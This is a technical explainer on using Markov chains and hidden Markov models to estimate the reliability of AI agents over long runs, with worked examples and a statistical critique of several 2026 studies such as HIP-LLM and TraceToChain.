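Suppose the agent has clean notes and has to get n invoices right. It must first succeed on the current one, which has a probability of 0.98. The notes then stay clean or become contaminated, and from that new state the agent must succeed on the other n − 1. The same reasoning works for any number of states. If θₛ is the average success rate in state s and Rₛ(n) is the chance of n successes in a row starting from s, then

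Rₛ(1) = θₛ

Rₛ(n) = θₛ × Σₛ′ Aₛₛ′ Rₛ′(n − 1)

For two invoices, this gives 0.98 × (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 0.953 from clean notes and 0.60 × (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.383 from contaminated notes. Putting these two results into the formula gives the values for three invoices, and so on.

| Invoices in a row | Clean notes at the start | Contaminated notes at the start | Long-run mix at the start | Independent invoices, same failure rate |
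|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The long-run column is five-sixths of the first column plus one-sixth of the second. When the agent starts with contaminated notes, the chance of an unbroken run falls quickly at first and then slowly, because in most surviving runs the agent repaired its notes early.

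The assessor can also run the calculation for a single type of invoice. Starting from the long-run mix, the chance of 20 successes is 54% if all the invoices are domestic and 17% if they are all in foreign currency.

The starting probabilities matter a good deal over 20 tasks. An assessor who knew nothing about the notes and gave each state an even chance would forecast 28%, compared with 42% for a typical moment and 49% after a reset.

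### Using outcomes as clues

Once a session is under way, the assessor can improve on the long-run mix by updating the chance that the notes are contaminated after each outcome. Each update accounts first for what the outcome suggests about the notes, then for any change in them before the next invoice. As an earlier section showed, one failure raises the chance that the notes are contaminated for the next invoice to 72%.

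| Outcomes seen so far | Chance that the notes are contaminated for the next invoice | Chance that the next 20 invoices all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 42% |
| One success | 12% | 44% |
| Ten successes | 4% | 47% |
| One failure | 72% | 19% |
| A failure, then a success | 56% | 25% |
| Two failures | 88% | 12% |

The HMM and a chain that uses only the last outcome differ most in the fifth row. One success after a failure does little to restore confidence in the notes, so the HMM's forecast stays far below the 44% forecast after a success alone.

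All these figures assume known probabilities. In practice, the assessor has to estimate the probabilities from the same outcomes used to infer the state.

### HIP-LLM, the independent model

In July 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied a hidden Markov model to language models. They built on HIP-LLM, an earlier model by some of the same researchers. HIP-LLM assumes that an LLM starts every task afresh.

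HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python exercises and data-science problems. It treats the success rates of subdomains in the same domain as related, so results from one inform the estimate for another. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If μ is the average success rate in the domain and ν is the strength of the pooling, measured in tasks, a subdomain with C successes in N tasks has the estimate

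(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 85% and ν is 30. An LLM that succeeds on 6 of 10 tasks in a new subdomain gets an estimate of 79%, because ten tasks provide little evidence compared with that from the rest of the domain. If it succeeds on 180 of 300 tasks, the estimate is 62%, close to the observed 60%. HIP-LLM also estimates μ and ν from the data.

HIP-LLM is also a Bayesian model, so it combines the test results with a prior, which describes what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor gives a range of priors, the model produces a range of conclusions. In a simulated test with 1,900 tasks and a true success rate of 58.6%, the median estimate ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior.

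HIP-LLM calculates the probability of succeeding at n tasks in a row by raising the overall success rate to the nth power. Its developers examined memory by asking an LLM 300 yes-or-no reading questions in one conversation, during which the retained text grew to about 201 kilobytes. They then compared HIP-LLM's results at a success rate of 91.5%, representing independence, with its results at 94.0% and 94.5%, representing growing dependence. They concluded that dependence mainly produced "controlled shifts".

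But that comparison changes the success rate while keeping the tasks independent, so it can't show the effect of clustered failures. Even a small change in the rate matters over a long run. The chance of 20 successes in a row is 17% at a success rate of 91.5% and 29% at 94.0%.

### Adding hidden states

The July 2026 study keeps the domains, subdomains and partial pooling, but gives each subdomain a separate success rate in each hidden state. Its authors estimated all of these values with Gibbs sampling, which alternates between guessing the states and guessing the probabilities:

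1. Given the current probabilities, draw a plausible state for every task in the session.
2. Given those states, count the successes in each state and draw new success rates that fit the counts.
3. Count the moves between states and draw a new transition matrix.
4. Propose new values for μ and ν, and accept or reject them according to how well they fit.

For example, if one round assigns 1,650 invoices to the clean state and 1,617 of them succeeded, the next success rate for that state will be close to 98%. The study ran 12,000 rounds, discarded the first 2,000 and kept every second one after that. Applying the recursion to each of the 5,000 remaining sets of values gives a distribution for the n-task reliability, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the credible interval.

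The tasks came from four benchmarks. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H contains multiple-choice reading questions. The researchers call these two benchmarks reasoning. MBPP and DS-1000 contain programming tasks, which the researchers scored by running the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each completed the reasoning tasks in one continuous conversation and the coding tasks in another. Every conversation fit within the context window, so neither model lost earlier tasks.

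To choose the number of states, the study fitted each model to the first 70% of a session and used it to forecast the rest. The predictive log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcomes that followed. A score closer to zero is better, and a score one unit higher means the model assigned those outcomes about 2.7 times the probability.

The researchers settled on three states for Claude's reasoning session and GPT-5.2's coding session, and one state for the other two. In a model with one state, outcomes are independent. They examined the fitted states for Claude's reasoning session, in which the states tended to persist:

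| State | Success rate | Chance of staying for the next task | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.978 | 45 tasks |
| 2 | 0.162 | 0.939 | 16 tasks |
| 3 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 21 tasks |

The estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was 0.130 for one LLM and 0.146 for the other. The interval for Claude's next reasoning task was much wider than HIP-LLM's. The study concludes that models that assume independence may underestimate uncertainty and lead to overconfident claims.

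### How strong the evidence for dependence is

The variance calculations for the invoice agent show that this conclusion is true in general. It is much less clear whether the Claude and GPT-5.2 sessions are examples of it. The study's log scores are the most direct evidence, because hidden states, if real, should help predict what comes next.

| Data | Log score, independent tasks | Log score, three states | Gain from three states |
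|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | −72.427 | −72.215 | 0.212 |
| Claude, coding | −21.539 | −23.047 | −1.508 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −70.203 | −70.379 | −0.176 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | −25.633 | −25.363 | 0.270 |
| Simulated, dependent | −737.65 | −716.73 | 20.92 |
| Simulated, independent | −717.93 | −718.23 | −0.30 |

The two gains that led to the choice of three states are tiny. A gain of 0.212 means that the three-state model gave the whole run of later outcomes 1.24 times the probability that the one-state model did. The loss for GPT-5.2's reasoning is almost as large, and the loss for Claude's coding is several times larger. The study describes the values in the last row as nearly identical, but they differ by 0.30, which is more than either gain.

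The researchers simulated outcomes from an HMM whose states had a 90% chance of persisting. The evidence of dependence was clear in these data, with the three-state model beating HIP-LLM by about 21 units. The scores suggest that the simulated session was about ten times as long as Claude's reasoning session, but the gain per task was also about ten times larger. This result supports the method by showing that the model can detect strong dependence.

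The states reported for Claude would also be easy to detect. With those success rates and transition probabilities, Claude would fail 60% of the time after a failure and 18% of the time after a success. Over 100 later tasks, a model that used only the last outcome should gain about nine log units over one that assumed independence, but the three-state model gained 0.2. A session that stayed in one state could show a smaller gain, but the gap between the expected and reported gains is large.

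The same values imply a long-run success rate of 69%, while the study's estimate for the next task is 89%. These can both be right, because a session that ended in the best state would have a forecast of about 93%. The gap could also arise if Claude was rarely in one or two of the states, because the estimated success rates for those states would then depend heavily on the prior. The numbering of the states can also change during Gibbs sampling, and unless the analyst prevents this, averages for "state 2" mix several different states.

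### What the wider interval means

Most of the study's argument rests on the width of its intervals. If time order caused the extra width, shuffling the outcomes should have removed it. When the researchers fully shuffled Claude's reasoning outcomes and refitted the three-state model, the interval widened slightly, from 0.2182 to 0.2279. Shuffling in blocks, which keeps neighbouring tasks together, narrowed it to 0.2047. The width barely changed when the order was random, so it must come mostly from something other than time order, although the researchers take these results as a sign that order affects the inferred dependence.

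The simulations point to the model itself:

| Simulated data | Model | Error in the estimate | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | Three states | 0.0006 | 0.1621 |
| Dependent | HIP-LLM | 0.0075 | 0.0244 |
| Independent | Three states | 0.0217 | 0.1457 |
| Independent | HIP-LLM | 0.0080 | 0.0257 |

When the tasks were independent, the three-state model's interval was still almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's, so a wide interval does not show that outcomes depend on one another. The three-state model has many more values to estimate, and the data may provide little information about states that the LLM rarely enters.

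The table also doesn't show that HIP-LLM's intervals are too narrow. In both simulations its error is less than half the width of its interval, so the interval probably contained the true value. To test for overconfidence, the researchers would need to simulate several hundred dependent sessions and count how often each model's 95% interval contains the true value. For the real sessions, they could refit the models to several hundred shuffles and check whether the original order gives a larger gain in log score than 95% of the shuffles.

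### The 20-task figures

The values 0.130 and 0.146 cannot be directly compared with what independence would predict, because the study gives no 20-task figure for HIP-LLM on these sessions and the two models define the quantity differently. HIP-LLM gives the chance of success on 20 tasks drawn from all domains. The HMM study calculates a 20-task figure for each domain and averages them, so its result describes sessions that stay in one domain and, as the study acknowledges, does not cover sessions that switch between domains.

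Rough calculations for Claude show how much these choices matter. They use the study's next-task estimates, 0.893 for reasoning and 0.656 for coding, and the 85% weight that HIP-LLM gave to reasoning on the same benchmarks.

| Assumptions, all with independent tasks | Chance of 20 successes |
|---|---|
| Tasks from both domains in each session, exact success rates | 5% |
| One domain per session, exact success rates | 9% |
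| One domain per session, reasoning rate as uncertain as in the study | about 15% |

Uncertainty about the success rate raises the average chance of a long run because high rates increase that chance greatly, while low rates can't push it below zero. The published figures lie between the last two rows, so they could arise without any dependence between tasks. On their own, they don't show how much clustering affects a long session.

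### Other reasons for extra states

Extra states can clearly improve a model even when memory is not the reason. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) simulated data with features that a basic HMM leaves out, including outliers, differences between individuals and states that last for irregular periods. Extra states can account for these features, so common selection criteria often choose too many. For an agent, an extra state could represent a batch of hard invoices or an outage rather than memory.

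The criteria can also give different answers on well-behaved data. *Are Information criteria good enough* (2023) tested several of them on simulated sequences with a known number of states. With three true states and 250 observations, AIC selected three states in 87% of simulations, while BIC, which usually penalises extra states more heavily, did so in 49%. ICL always selected two, and DIC selected four or more in 94% of simulations. With 500 observations, BIC selected three in 96% of simulations, but ICL and DIC still did badly.

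AIC and BIC score a model on the data used to fit it and subtract a penalty for each extra parameter. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) explains that HMMs violate the assumptions behind both penalties. A model with too many states can fit equally well with many different sets of parameter values, but the theory requires a single best set. Forecasting unseen outcomes, as the July 2026 study did, avoids this problem, but that study used only one split of one session, which is a small test.

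The study also cites *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) to support its choice of model. That paper found that LLMs can predict sequences generated by an HMM, often nearly as well as a method that is given the true probabilities. This ability is little evidence that an LLM's own failures follow an HMM.

The study describes its experiment as a proof of concept and says the results are not direct evidence of context building up in real use. It also warns that an operational profile for a whole population can hide large differences between users, just as averages for a fleet of self-driving cars can hide differences between individual vehicles.

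### Many sessions instead of one

Lengthening the conversation is not enough to apply an HMM to an agent with memory, because a long session still contains few changes of state. In 2,000 invoices, the agent's notes become contaminated about 33 times. Even if the assessor could see every change, the 95% interval for the contamination rate would run from about 1.4% to 2.8%. The chance of 20 successes from clean notes would then lie between 43% and 54%, before allowing for other uncertainty. Inferring the changes from outcomes widens the range.

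One session also has only one beginning, so it can't show how often sessions start in each state. The July 2026 study assumed that a new session is equally likely to start in any of them, on the grounds that the starting state matters less as a session goes on. That is true, but the starting state's effect may not fade within 20 tasks. With many sessions, the assessor can estimate the starting probabilities and hold back whole sessions for testing.

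The assessor can start some of those sessions with notes known to be bad, and so measure the success rate in the bad state directly, without guessing when the agent was in it. Xiong and colleagues similarly added wrong records to the memory of a driving agent. Its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, even though it could not save new records.

### Using the agent's own records

An agent's logs contain better clues than its outcomes alone. The assessor can let the chance of contamination depend on recorded events, which statisticians call covariates:

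ln(odds of contamination) = γ₀ + γ₁ × (1 if the agent wrote to memory, otherwise 0) + γ₂ × (1 if a tool returned an error, otherwise 0)

Suppose the invoice agent writes a note after a quarter of its invoices, and 8% of those notes contaminate the file. The average contamination rate is still 2% per invoice. But if the notes start clean and the repair rate stays the same, the chance of 20 successes is 67% in a session with no writes and 19% in one where the agent writes after every invoice. A model without the covariate would give 49% for both.

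The age of a note matters too. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks that they could rarely complete without experience from an earlier task. They succeeded 97 to 100% of the time with valid experience in the conversation. With out-of-date experience, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. Out-of-date experience was also harmful when the agent kept it in a memory file, retrieved selected notes or saved a reusable script. The assessor should record whether a tool has changed since the agent wrote its notes, and how often the agent has used it. A single success rate for the "contaminated" state would hide the decline from 46% to 26%.

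Asking the agent whether its notes are still correct gives weaker evidence. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites work in which the best models detected an invalidated memory only about 55% of the time. In its own experiment, the labels an agent put on its entries helped only if they were accurate, and they were not. Checking a sample of notes against the original documents takes more work, but it reveals the hidden state at that point.

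The sequence of actions within a task may also help. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learned a model of an agent's usual actions, such as searching, editing and running code, and could use unusual sequences to flag failing runs of a coding agent before they finished. Unusual behaviour on one invoice might similarly be a sign, before anyone checks the entry, that the notes have gone wrong.

### States that fit how memory works

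Two states may be too few for an agent that keeps records of its past work. Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, in which the agent writes rules for each task and discards them afterwards but keeps its records. Since errors can return through those records, an assessor might need a third state, in which the agent currently has no wrong rule but is likely to form one again.

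A basic HMM also assumes that an outcome has no direct effect on the next state. The invoice example satisfies this by design, but a real agent might write a bad lesson to memory because it failed a task. In that case, the assessor can use one transition matrix after successes and another after failures. The recursion for unbroken runs of successes uses only the first matrix. Transition rates may also change as a session gets longer, and a later section covers methods for handling this.

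The state also has to carry over between types of task. In the July 2026 study, each domain had its own states, which suited an experiment with separate conversations. But an agent that uses one notes file for invoices and expense claims can pick up a wrong tax rule from an invoice and apply it to a claim. If both kinds of task have the success rates of the invoice example and a session contains ten of each, a model with one shared state gives a 42% chance that all 20 succeed. Two separate models, each changing state only on its own tasks, would give 0.61 × 0.61, or 37%, because they treat the file as two files that can go wrong independently.

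The forecast for long runs needs a direct check, whatever states the assessor chooses. If the model predicts a 42% chance of success for 20-task sessions and 30 of 100 new sessions succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 22% to 40%, and the model is probably too optimistic. A good log score on single tasks would not rule this out, since small errors in the forecast for each task can add up over 20 tasks.

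## Markov chains for the steps and tool calls within a run

The models so far treat each task as a single success or failure, but a task is a series of steps in which the agent plans, calls tools and repairs mistakes, and each step affects the next. Agents with the same success rate can take different steps. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Given one attempt per bug, both solved the same share, but they divided their steps differently between editing code and testing it.

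Unlike a success rate, a Markov chain that describes an agent's runs step by step can, if it describes them well enough, show where runs go wrong, whether the agent would do better with more steps, and which kind of step is most worth improving.

### Cheung's model of program modules

Software engineers first built such chains for ordinary programs, with modules in place of steps. Cheung (1980) observed in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model* that a program with known errors can still serve people who never use the faulty parts. Reliability therefore depends on how well each module works and how often people use it.

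Let Rᵢ be the chance that module i does its work correctly, and Pᵢⱼ the chance that module j runs next if module i does. The program then moves from i to j with probability RᵢPᵢⱼ and fails in module i with probability 1 − Rᵢ. Correct completion and failure are absorbing states, meaning a run ends when it reaches either one. The program's reliability is the chance that a run ends in correct completion.

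Suppose a menu that never fails leads to a search module that works 99.9% of the time and a report module that works 98% of the time. Both return to the menu, and the user leaves on 10% of visits to it. If the user chooses search on 88% of visits and reports on 2%, the chance of a session without a failure is

0.10 / (1 − 0.88 × 0.999 − 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.987

A user with the opposite habits completes only 85.0% of sessions, although the program is the same.

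In *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure*, Littlewood (1979) had already let each module have its own distribution of running times and included failures in the transfers between modules. Many variants followed. In *How Different Architecture Based Software Reliability Models Are Related?*, Goševa-Popstojanova, Trivedi and Mathur (2000) argued that most were ad hoc and tended to hide the structure they shared.

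*Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses a simpler formula, multiplying the reliabilities of the stages in a pipeline. This is the special case of a Markov chain in which each stage leads only to the next one or to failure. The product works for a fixed pipeline, but not for an agent that decides during the run how many tool calls to make and can return to an earlier kind of step.

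### The chance of success within a step budget

Take an agent that handles refund requests and has three kinds of step. The probabilities are invented.

| Current step | Planning next | Tool call next | Repair next | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Tool call | 0.85 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Repair | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first three columns of numbers form the matrix Q, which gives the probabilities of moving between working states. The success column is the vector r. Every run starts with planning, and each move uses one step, including the move to success or failure.

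To succeed on exactly step t + 1, the agent must make t moves among the working states and then exit to success. The matrix Qᵗ gives the chance of being in each working state after t moves, so the chance of success within d steps is the planning entry of

R(d) = r + Qr + Q²r + … + Qᵈ⁻¹r = (I − Qᵈ)Nr, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. As d grows, Qᵈ approaches zero because every run eventually ends, and the chance of eventual success is the entry of Nr for planning.

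With only three states, a reader can calculate the probability of eventual success without matrices. After a tool call, the agent returns to planning directly with probability 0.85 and through repair with probability 0.13 × 0.70, for a total of 0.941. If u is the probability of eventual success from planning, then u = 0.28 + 0.70 × 0.941 × u, so u = 0.28 / 0.3413 = 0.82.

| Step budget | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
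|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Allowing a second step does not raise the agent's chance of finishing, because the agent can only finish from the planning state and needs at least two moves to return there. Raising the limit from 10 steps to 20 increases the chance by nine percentage points, and removing the limit adds about one more.

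*Measuring the Unmeasurable*, which applies these formulas to AI agents, calls R(d) the "reliability decay curve". The name is confusing because R(d) can only rise as the step budget grows. Other curves of agent reliability plot success against task length and usually fall, since longer tasks offer more chances to fail. An assessor should therefore check what the horizontal axis measures before comparing curves.

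Each entry of N is the expected number of visits to a state before the run ends. Starting from planning, the refund agent makes an average of 2.93 visits to planning, 2.05 to tool calls and 0.27 to repair. Multiplying each number of visits by that state's failure probability shows where failures happen. Repair accounts for only 5% of the steps but about 45% of the failures.

### Estimating the effect of a change

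Suppose the developers improve repair so that it returns to planning 90% of the time instead of 70%. Recalculating the chain gives an eventual success rate of 0.867. A first-order sensitivity formula estimates the gain without solving the chain again:

change in success ≈ (expected visits to the changed state) × (change in probability) × (chance of success from the new destination)

This gives an increase of 0.267 × 0.20 × 0.820 = 0.044, for a predicted success rate of 0.864. The formula slightly underestimates the increase because it leaves out the additional runs that return to planning, reach repair again and benefit a second time. In matrix form, if the change to Q is εΔ, the estimated increase is the planning entry of εNΔNr.

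By the formula, moving one percentage point of probability from failure to planning raises eventual success almost eight times as much at a tool call as at a repair, because the agent calls a tool almost eight times as often as it repairs. Removing the 2% failure rate of tool calls would raise the probability of eventual success to 0.855, nearly as large an increase as the 20-point improvement in repair gives.

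*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also gives an upper bound on the effect of a change and recommends it for screening ideas before running a new benchmark. The bound can be too loose for that. In this example, the bound for a ten-point change to repair exceeds 1, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. The first-order estimate is much more useful here.

Both calculations assume that the other rows stay the same, but that may be wrong for an agent, because a better repair tool could also change how it plans. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check in *Consistency as a Testable Property*. They run an agent on original and altered versions of a task and test whether the two sets of action sequences could come from the same distribution. Their agents coped with reworded instructions but were brittle when the task's structure changed, such as when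 the researchers renamed functions in the code. A developer who adds a tool should test whether the agent's other steps still follow the old pattern before relying on the old probabilities.

### From recorded steps to states

A program's modules have clear boundaries, but the steps in an agent's log are a mixture of free text, tool calls and error messages. Someone has to decide which of them count as the same state. Tran-Truong and Le developed a method for this called TraceToChain and published it in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* in April 2026. It builds the chain as follows:

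1. Describe each step with numbers. These can record the type of tool, whether the step was a retry and any error code, or they can come from a language model that converts the agent's reasoning into a vector.
2. Group similar steps with Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups.
3. Choose the number of groups by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each step is to its own group than to the nearest other one. Each group becomes a state.
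4. Count the moves between states and the exits to success and failure.

TraceToChain then smooths the counts so that no move has a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the sample. If there are m states, cᵢ counted moves out of state i, and cᵢⱼ of them to j, the estimate is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2)

The 2 accounts for the success and failure exits. Suppose the refund agent visits repair 20 times, returning to planning 14 times and failing six times. The smoothed chance of returning is 15/25, or 60%, instead of the observed 70%. Smoothing also gives repair a 4% chance of leading straight to success, which never happened. With 200 visits in the same proportions, the smoothed chance of returning would be 69%.

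Smoothing can seriously overstate how often a very reliable agent fails. Adding 1 to each count gives a state with 200 visits and no failures a failure probability of about 0.5% per visit, and an agent that passes through it 50 times in a run would appear to fail there in more than a fifth of runs. The assessor can add less than 1 to each count, or leave out moves that the system's design makes impossible.

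An agent's run may also hit a step limit before it succeeds or fails. TraceToChain keeps the transitions from such a run but adds no final transition to success or failure, so its estimate for a larger step limit assumes that unfinished runs would have continued like the others.

### What a good match can and can't show

A chain fitted to unsmoothed counts from completed runs that all start in the same state will exactly reproduce the share of runs that succeeded, even if it describes the agent poorly. Every visit to a state begins with an entry and ends with an exit, so the expected visits calculated from N equal the average visits in the data. If 820 of 1,000 refund runs succeed, any grouping of steps into states that gives every run the same starting state yields a success rate of 0.82. The assessor therefore has to test the chain on something other than the overall success rate.

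TraceToChain makes two checks. One compares the chain with a second-order version, in which the next step depends on the current state and the one before it. The comparison uses AIC, the score described in the last section. If ℓ is the log-likelihood and k the number of free parameters, the difference is

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

A positive value favours the first-order chain. With five states, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and a full second-order chain has 150, so the second-order chain is favoured only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 120. A small set of runs may therefore give a positive value because it contains too little evidence against the first-order chain.

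The other check is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. TraceToChain applies it to the number of steps in successful runs. The test leaves out failed runs, so it can't detect a wrong success rate. If half of all runs failed at the start for an unrelated reason, the step counts of the remaining successes could still match the predicted distribution and pass the test.

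In simulations, the two checks together accepted all 30 data sets from a first-order chain and rejected all 15 from a second-order chain. The test of success times rejected none of the 15, so all the rejections came from AIC. The AIC differences ranged from −1,310 to −1,540, which means the dependence was very strong. These results don't show whether the checks would detect a weaker dependence.

The method also reports uncertainty in two ways. A Bayesian calculation gives an interval for each probability from its counts. A bootstrap repeatedly resamples whole runs with replacement and refits the chain to show how much the results vary. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated chance of success directly after a retry is 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%, which matches a single success in 51 visits. If an assessor runs each task several times, the bootstrap should resample whole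 tasks rather than individual runs, because runs of the same task share its difficulty.

### Results on simulated runs

The main test of TraceToChain used seven sets of 400 simulated runs. Tran-Truong and Le based the states on summaries from MAST, a study of how multi-agent systems fail, and named the sets after agent designs such as ReAct. They generated each set from a known absorbing chain, added noise to the descriptions of the steps, and cut off about 5% of runs early. For each set, TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 runs and predicted the other 200.

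The largest gap between the predicted and observed success curves had a median of 4.8 percentage points across the sets and never exceeded 5.3. This is close agreement, because chance alone can move a success rate measured on 200 runs by several points. All seven sets also passed the test of success times, with p-values of at least 0.78, but that test assumes continuous measurements and rejects too rarely when the data are whole numbers of steps.

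The runs came from the kind of chain that TraceToChain fits, so the result shows that the method can recover such a chain from noisy records. It can't show whether real agents behave like such a chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* acknowledges this and leaves tests on raw SWE-bench and τ-bench runs for later, because those tests need stable definitions of each step's features.

The paper describes its comparison of named designs as illustrative, and its figures for them are not measurements of those designs. In one table, the rates at which the states of "react" exit to success and failure imply an eventual success rate between 29% and 51%, but another table gives 5.8%. The first table's chain has six states, the second's has nine, and the one in the held-out test has five.

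Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which can make forecasts for a larger step budget inaccurate. Suppose an agent never fails outright but has a 40% chance of finishing an easy task at each step and a 4% chance of finishing a hard one. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and every test run stops after ten steps. A chain with one working state, fitted to all the runs together, gives a 12.2% chance of finishing at each step.

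| Step budget | Actual success rate | Forecast from the fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 48% |
| 10 | 66% | 73% |
| 20 | 78% | 93% |

By the tenth step nearly all the unfinished tasks are hard, but the chain predicts that they will finish as quickly as the average task. The error is already visible at five and ten steps, so the assessor should compare the whole predicted curve with the observed one before extending it. Separate chains for easy and hard tasks would solve the problem if the assessor can tell the two kinds of task apart. For coding agents, *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) has data that would help with this, from 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks, with a few gaps.

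### How memory breaks the first-order assumption

Differences in the agent's notes cause a similar problem. Suppose the refund agent starts 21% of its runs with a wrong note about the refund policy, saved during an earlier run. The note stays throughout the run and makes tool calls riskier.

| | Runs with correct notes | Runs with the wrong note | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call leads to planning | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
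| Tool call leads to repair | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Tool call leads to failure | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Eventual success of the run | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The last column matches the original chain, so an assessor who ignores the notes would fit that chain to these runs. The chain would give the right overall success rate, but its forecasts for a run in progress could be badly wrong. Suppose the agent's first two tool calls needed repair and it is now planning again. The chain still puts its chance of success at 82%, but the true chance is 68%, because the two repairs make it 86% likely that the agent has the wrong note.

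TraceToChain's checks would probably not detect this. A second-order chain also uses the step before the current one, but for every tool call that step is planning, whether the notes are right or wrong, so it adds no information about the notes. The success curve wouldn't help much either, since the actual and predicted values differ by less than half a percentage point at every step budget.

Comparing steps further apart can reveal the problem. Under the chain, an agent in repair has a 6.4% chance of being in repair again three steps later, but the actual chance is 11.1%. In 1,000 runs, with about 267 repairs, the assessor would expect 17 such returns and see about 30. In 200 runs, the corresponding counts would be about three and six, which are too close to tell apart.

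### Splitting states, longer histories and durations

The most direct remedy is to treat a tool call with correct notes and a tool call with a wrong note as separate states. This requires a record of the notes and someone to check them. If nobody can tell which notes are wrong, the assessor needs a hidden state, as in the last section. The alternatives are a chain in which the next state depends on more of the earlier states, or a semi-Markov model, which gives each state its own distribution of durations.

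| Model | Free probabilities with five working states | What it can describe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order chain | 30 | Effects of the current kind of step | Anything earlier that the state doesn't record |
| States split by correct or wrong notes | 60 if the notes stay the same during a run, 110 if they can change | Lasting effects of the notes | Conditions that nobody recorded |
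| Second-order chain | 150 | Effects of the last two steps | A bad write many steps ago |
| Third-order chain | 750 | Effects of the last three steps | A bad write many steps ago |
| Semi-Markov model | 25, plus a distribution of durations for each state | Slow tools, time limits, a fixed number of retries | A wrong note that still matters after the agent moves to another kind of step |

Splitting states leaves less data for each one. In 200 runs the refund agent reaches repair about 53 times, so the estimated chance of going from repair back to planning has a margin of about ±12 percentage points. Separating those visits according to the condition of the notes leaves about 26 in each group and widens the margin to about ±18 points. But the assessor only has to split the rows that differ. In this example the notes affect only what happens after a tool call, so the repair visits can stay together.

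Higher-order chains, which condition on more previous steps, soon have too little data to estimate their transitions. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that chains used to distinguish human from machine writing became less accurate as their order increased, and attributes this to extremely sparse transition counts.

A semi-Markov model is useful when a run is limited by time instead of steps. If planning takes 10 seconds on average, a tool call 30 and a repair 60, weighting these durations by the expected visits in N gives an average run of 107 seconds. Only the average durations are needed for that calculation, but the chance of finishing within two minutes depends on how much individual durations vary.

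Another approach uses recorded runs to determine which states to split. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to sort each action and its result into categories. It then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, with a separate branch for each different history, and merges branches when what happens next looks statistically similar. Two tool calls with the same label can therefore remain separate states if what follows tends to differ between their histories. Nobody has to specify what the agent remembers, but the method needs enough runs to tell similar branches apart. The study, presented as a proof of concept, used only 20 runs for each of 12 scenarios, so the method may merge histories that really differ.

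### Tests on real runs

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) used Markov chains learned from agents' runs to predict unsafe states before the agent reached them. For a household robot, the estimated chance of running a microwave with a fork inside rose from 4% at the start to 34% once the fork was in. Stopping the robot at a low risk threshold prevented most unsafe outcomes but left only 17.5% of tasks completed. Asking it to reconsider instead kept completion at 80.4% but prevented fewer unsafe outcomes.

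*Automata from Agent Traces* has since tested several of the same ideas on public records of real agents. It measured, in bits, how uncertain the next step is to an observer who knows the previous steps. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

| Previous steps known | SWE-agent (coding) | SWE-smith (synthetic coding tasks) | Mind2Web (web browsing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
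| One | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Three | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The most recent step contains most of the useful information, but for SWE-agent the step before it removes a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, so a first-order chain leaves out useful information. The rise in estimated uncertainty for Mind2Web must be an estimation error, because extra information can't increase the true uncertainty on average. These estimates become unreliable when the histories are longer than the data can support.

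The paper also compared how well models of different sizes predicted the next step, with scores in bits, where lower is better. A model with one state for each kind of step averaged 0.93. A method that kept between 382 and 59,510 states scored 3.40, worse than the 2.44 of a model that ignored the history.

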